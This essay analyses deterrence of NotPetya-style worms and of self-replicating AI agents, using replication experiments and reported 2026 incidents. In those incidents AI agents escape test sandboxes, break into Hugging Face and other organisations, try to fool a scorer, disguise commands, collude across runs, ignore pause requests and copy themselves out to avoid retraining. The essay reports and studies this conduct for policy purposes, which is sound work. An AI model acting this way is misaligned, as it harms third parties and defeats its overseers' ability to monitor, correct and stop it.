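On 27 June 2017 a worm later named NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. It disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro there, then reached hundreds of organisations around the world (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023). It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody is known to have had a key that could restore the data. The victims included the drug company Merck, the shipping company Maersk and a port in Mumbai. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost its most important computer systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

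NotPetya seems to have been aimed at Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was there. That figure probably reflects the number of infected computers more than the money lost, because Ukraine's losses were at most about $560 million, less than 6% of the total. An article in Vice points out that nobody can prove what the makers intended without seeing their plans. They may have lost control of a weapon meant only for Ukraine, but there are other possible explanations.

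Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the White House promised "international consequences". The United States imposed sanctions that year, and the European Union followed in 2020. In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, all of whom lived in Russia. The charges also cover attacks on the 2018 Winter Olympics and an attempt to get into the Georgian parliament's network in 2019. If the 2019 allegation is accurate, the first sanctions did not stop the unit.

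Attribution was slow but succeeded, so the weak part of deterrence here was the punishment. In the earlier inequality, *p* was fairly high and *C* was low.

### Why blowback did not restrain its makers

NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, roughly estimated Russia's losses. Neither company's main business stopped, so he assumed that each lost about a fifth as much, relative to its revenue, as Maersk and Merck had. With an allowance for 18 other Russian victims, his total was $245 million, about 2.5% of the worldwide damage and 0.016% of Russia's yearly output. He admits that the one-fifth figure is arbitrary. But even a total three times as large would be far below the 0.2% of output at which some insurance scholars start to call an event severe.

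Johansmeyer concludes that the losses were too small to change Russia's calculations, and that governments may worry too much about cyberattacks spreading beyond their targets. His estimate supports the first conclusion better than the second. The worm's makers had to decide whether to release it before they knew how far it would spread, and one release that did Russia little harm is weak evidence of how large a risk they took.

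Limited losses are still the most plausible explanation. Companies could rebuild their computers, and Microsoft had released a fix for the main weakness more than three months earlier. The worm spread through connected networks but not across the open internet. A pandemic pathogen has no comparable limits, and the deaths it causes cannot be undone. The losses also fell on Russian companies, not on the officers accused of building the worm. A military unit that cares little about a bank's losses will treat its blowback, *S*, as close to zero.

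A little blowback may even have been useful to the attacker. Two days after the attack, Fortune (2017) reported that some researchers thought the harm to Russian energy companies could mean Moscow was not responsible. Russia later pointed to its own victims when it denied carrying out the attack. Suppose an attacker sees a 50% chance of a punishment that would do it 15 units of harm, for an expected loss of 7.5. If damage to its own companies adds a loss of 2 units but lowers the chance of punishment to 30%, its total expected loss falls to 6.5, and the attack becomes more attractive.

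Johansmeyer counts two other state operations that caused losses of at least $800 million: WannaCry, which he attributes to North Korea, and Yaha, which he attributes to India. Together with NotPetya, they caused about $40 billion in inflation-adjusted damage. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that blowback has done little to restrain the release of harmful software.

A replicating AI agent could be riskier for its owner than an ordinary worm, because it might look for another way into computers that have the fix that stops a worm. The owner would have less reason to expect its own losses to be limited. But an agent needs powerful computers to run on, so a state with few data centres would have less to fear from releasing one than its rivals would, much as a state that alone has a vaccine would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen.

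### How well AI agents can copy themselves

An AI agent has to do more than a worm to copy itself. It has to reach a computer powerful enough to run it, transfer a very large file and get the new copy working. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures the necessary skills separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

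That standard is fairly generous. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass it. A model could also manage each step separately and still fail to complete them all in order.

Air and colleagues therefore tested the whole process. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, running on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

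In separate trials of a single copying step, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release. The Claude models could not access their own files, so they installed copies of a Qwen model instead.

These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those refusals lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. But refusals give little protection when a model can be downloaded, because users can train it further to stop refusing. Renting a machine that can run the smaller model costs only $1–2 an hour, so price would not keep out the groups and individuals who are hardest to deter with threats of punishment.

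The test conditions made copying easier than it would be outside the experiment. Air and colleagues built each target with a single, simple weakness and no active defences, and they told the agent where to find the target. Every target also had the powerful chips that the model needed. The researchers think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they did not test. They also told the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would choose to. However, the researchers did little to improve the agents' chances of success, and stronger models have appeared since.

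### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to get a passing score on a difficult hacking test escaped their closed environment. They broke into parts of the company's own research network and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not describe any model copying itself to a new computer.

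After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had also entered real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that the models broke into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta has reported a similar incident.

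These incidents provide some of the evidence missing from the copying experiment, because the targets were real organisations that nobody had prepared for a test. But breaking into a company is only one of the steps an agent must complete before it can run there independently.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, but could open formal investigations that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The law exempts research, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether it covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to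 assess risks.

AI companies are much easier to deter than the GRU because they have known addresses and want to keep selling their products in Europe. But their incidents are hard to discover, and Anthropic's came to light only because the company searched its own records. Suppose outsiders would discover one in three hidden incidents, and a company expects a fine of 10 units if it reports one. The company does better by hiding the incident unless the penalty for hiding it is more than 30 units. A regulator that punishes reported and concealed escapes equally would therefore discourage companies from looking for them, just as heavy penalties for laboratory accidents encourage cover-ups.

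### Growth against removal

If a replicating agent gets loose, defenders have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the number doubles every day. After a day there are 2,000, and removing 40% of them leaves 1,200, which is more than the day before, while removing 60% leaves 800.

| Share removed each day | Daily growth | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
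| 40% | 1.2 | About 237,000 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.8 | About 1 |

As in an epidemic, the difference between 40% and 60% determines whether the outbreak takes over a vast number of machines or almost disappears. Even one surviving copy can start the growth again if defenders stop looking.

Faster copying makes the task much harder. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, it quadruples in a day, and defenders have to remove more than 75% of the copies each day to reduce the total. If it doubles every six hours, they have to remove about 94%.

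A replicating agent can also spread before defenders notice it. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Even an agent that doubled only once a day would grow from one copy to 1,024 in that time. If defenders noticed it after two days, there would be four copies.

Protecting machines in advance also helps, because slower growth is easier to control. If better security blocks half of the new copies, the population multiplies by 1.5 each day instead of doubling. Removing 40% of the copies each day would then shrink the population by 10% a day, whereas a doubling population would still grow by 20% a day. A shortage of suitable machines would also limit the spread, but perhaps not soon. If 10,000 machines could run the agent and it could reach all of them, one copy doubling daily would fill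 them in about two weeks.

The July incident shows how slowly people can respond even on their own network. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

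OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running during this test, and that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The copying in the experiment took about as long. But OpenAI can pause only what runs on its own computers, and stopping a copy on somebody else's machine would depend on that owner's much slower defences.

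An AI agent might not need to leave the company where it runs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident independently, predicts that agents will probably soon be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. The company would then supply the computing power, which would remove the main obstacle that Air and colleagues identified. If she is right, the share of copies removed each day could be close to zero. This is a forecast, however, and the July agents made little effort to hide from people.

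### Threatening the agent

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, expresses doubt that an uncontrolled AI would weigh threats as a human adversary does. Its recommendations for dealing with one therefore include no threats and are all forms of denial. It recommends studying such systems on a machine cut off from all networks and preparing specialised teams and equipment in advance. It also recommends keeping defensive methods more secret, because developers now train AI on public descriptions of how people detect and counter harmful behaviour.

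The July agents' behavior gives some evidence about how an AI responds to the prospect of a penalty. Cotra reports that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their test, but believed that an automated scorer would check their method. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check.

So the agents did anticipate a penalty and change their behaviour, which the Los Alamos researchers thought an uncontrolled AI might not do. But they tried to conceal the cheating instead of stopping. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. A threat could therefore make an agent harder to find if the agent sees a good chance of hiding.

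Threats can also prompt a model to try to escape. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy itself out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous replication attempts in its tests. Current models may have no lasting tendency to replicate, but some will try to copy themselves out if they learn that they would otherwise be retrained.

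A further weakness of threatening deletion is that it can work only if the agent expects to keep something by surrendering. Suppose an agent values reaching its goal at 100 units and estimates that it has a 20% chance of surviving long enough to reach it if it keeps spreading. Spreading is then worth 20 units. If the agent expects people to delete it after it surrenders, surrendering is worth nothing, so it keeps spreading. Cutting its chance of survival to 1% doesn't change the decision, because spreading is still worth 1 unit and surrendering is worth nothing.

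### Offering it a bargain

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, describe another prisoner's dilemma. If people and a capable AI have conflicting goals, people have reason to switch the AI off before it can harm them, and the AI has reason to disempower people before they can switch it off. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each side could then gain from trade, and would lose those gains by attacking.

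In the example above, suppose people offer the agent a deal worth 30 units. If it estimates a 90% chance that they will keep their word, the deal has an expected value of 27, and it accepts. If it estimates only a 50% chance, the expected value is 15, and it goes on spreading. Courts that reliably enforced contracts with AIs could raise the agent's estimate enough for it to accept.

Better defences would help too. If the agent's chance of surviving fell from 20% to 10%, spreading would be worth only 10, and it would accept even the deal it half trusted. Deterrence by denial therefore reduces how much a bargain must offer, and the bargain gives the agent a reason to stop, which a threat of deletion does not.

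The proposal has some serious difficulties. If escaped agents got better terms than obedient ones, other agents would have a reason to escape, so people would have to offer the rights before any agent escaped. An agent could also spend its earnings on more computing power, which would make it harder to control if it later broke the deal. It would have reason to keep trading only while people had something it could not more easily take.

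Bargaining also requires an agent that wants something that lasts beyond its present task, that people can provide and that is worth having even in part. A promise of property next year is worthless to an agent that only wants to pass a test in the next few hours, and the July agents seem to have been closer to that kind. An agent that would accept only complete success could not bargain either, unless the deal improved its chances. By contrast, the Los Alamos argument requires an agent that values nothing people can still take away, because threats might work on any other agent.

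Developers are training agents to work on longer tasks. Air and colleagues cite the argument that an agent with a long-term goal has more reason to stay running and gather resources. Such an agent would be more dangerous than one whose goal lasts only until a test ends, but it would also have more to lose and more use for a contract.

### Whether the copies act as one

A government that wanted to threaten or bargain with a replicating agent would have to know whether it was dealing with one adversary or thousands.

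| | Copies share one aim | Copies act separately |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to delete one copy | Means little, because the rest carry on | May influence that copy |
| Deal with one copy | May hold for all of them | Leaves the others free |

Copies of an AI agent that share an aim resemble a group whose members are willing to die for it. They are hard to deter individually, but a threat to the whole population might still work if defenders could carry it out.

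The July agents were runs of OpenAI's models that the company had meant to keep separate. According to Cotra, about 1,200 of them found ways to exchange messages, and about 700 worked together against Hugging Face. Several volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their tasks, and ended their runs early so that the others could learn from the results. A threat to shut down one run would have done little to deter these agents.

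But the agents did not all act together. OpenAI reports that they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, and a few acted to stop the others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated over whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to in a message. A promise from an agent like that would be unreliable, because the next message might lead it to break the promise. Defenders might be able to use the same weakness to persuade copies to stop, though OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

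Any deal with a replicating agent would be fragile because each copy could break it on its own. If 1,000 copies accepted a deal and each had a 99% chance of keeping it, about ten would break it. Even one of them, doubling daily, could replace the whole population in ten days. People would still have to quickly find and remove the copies that broke the deal.
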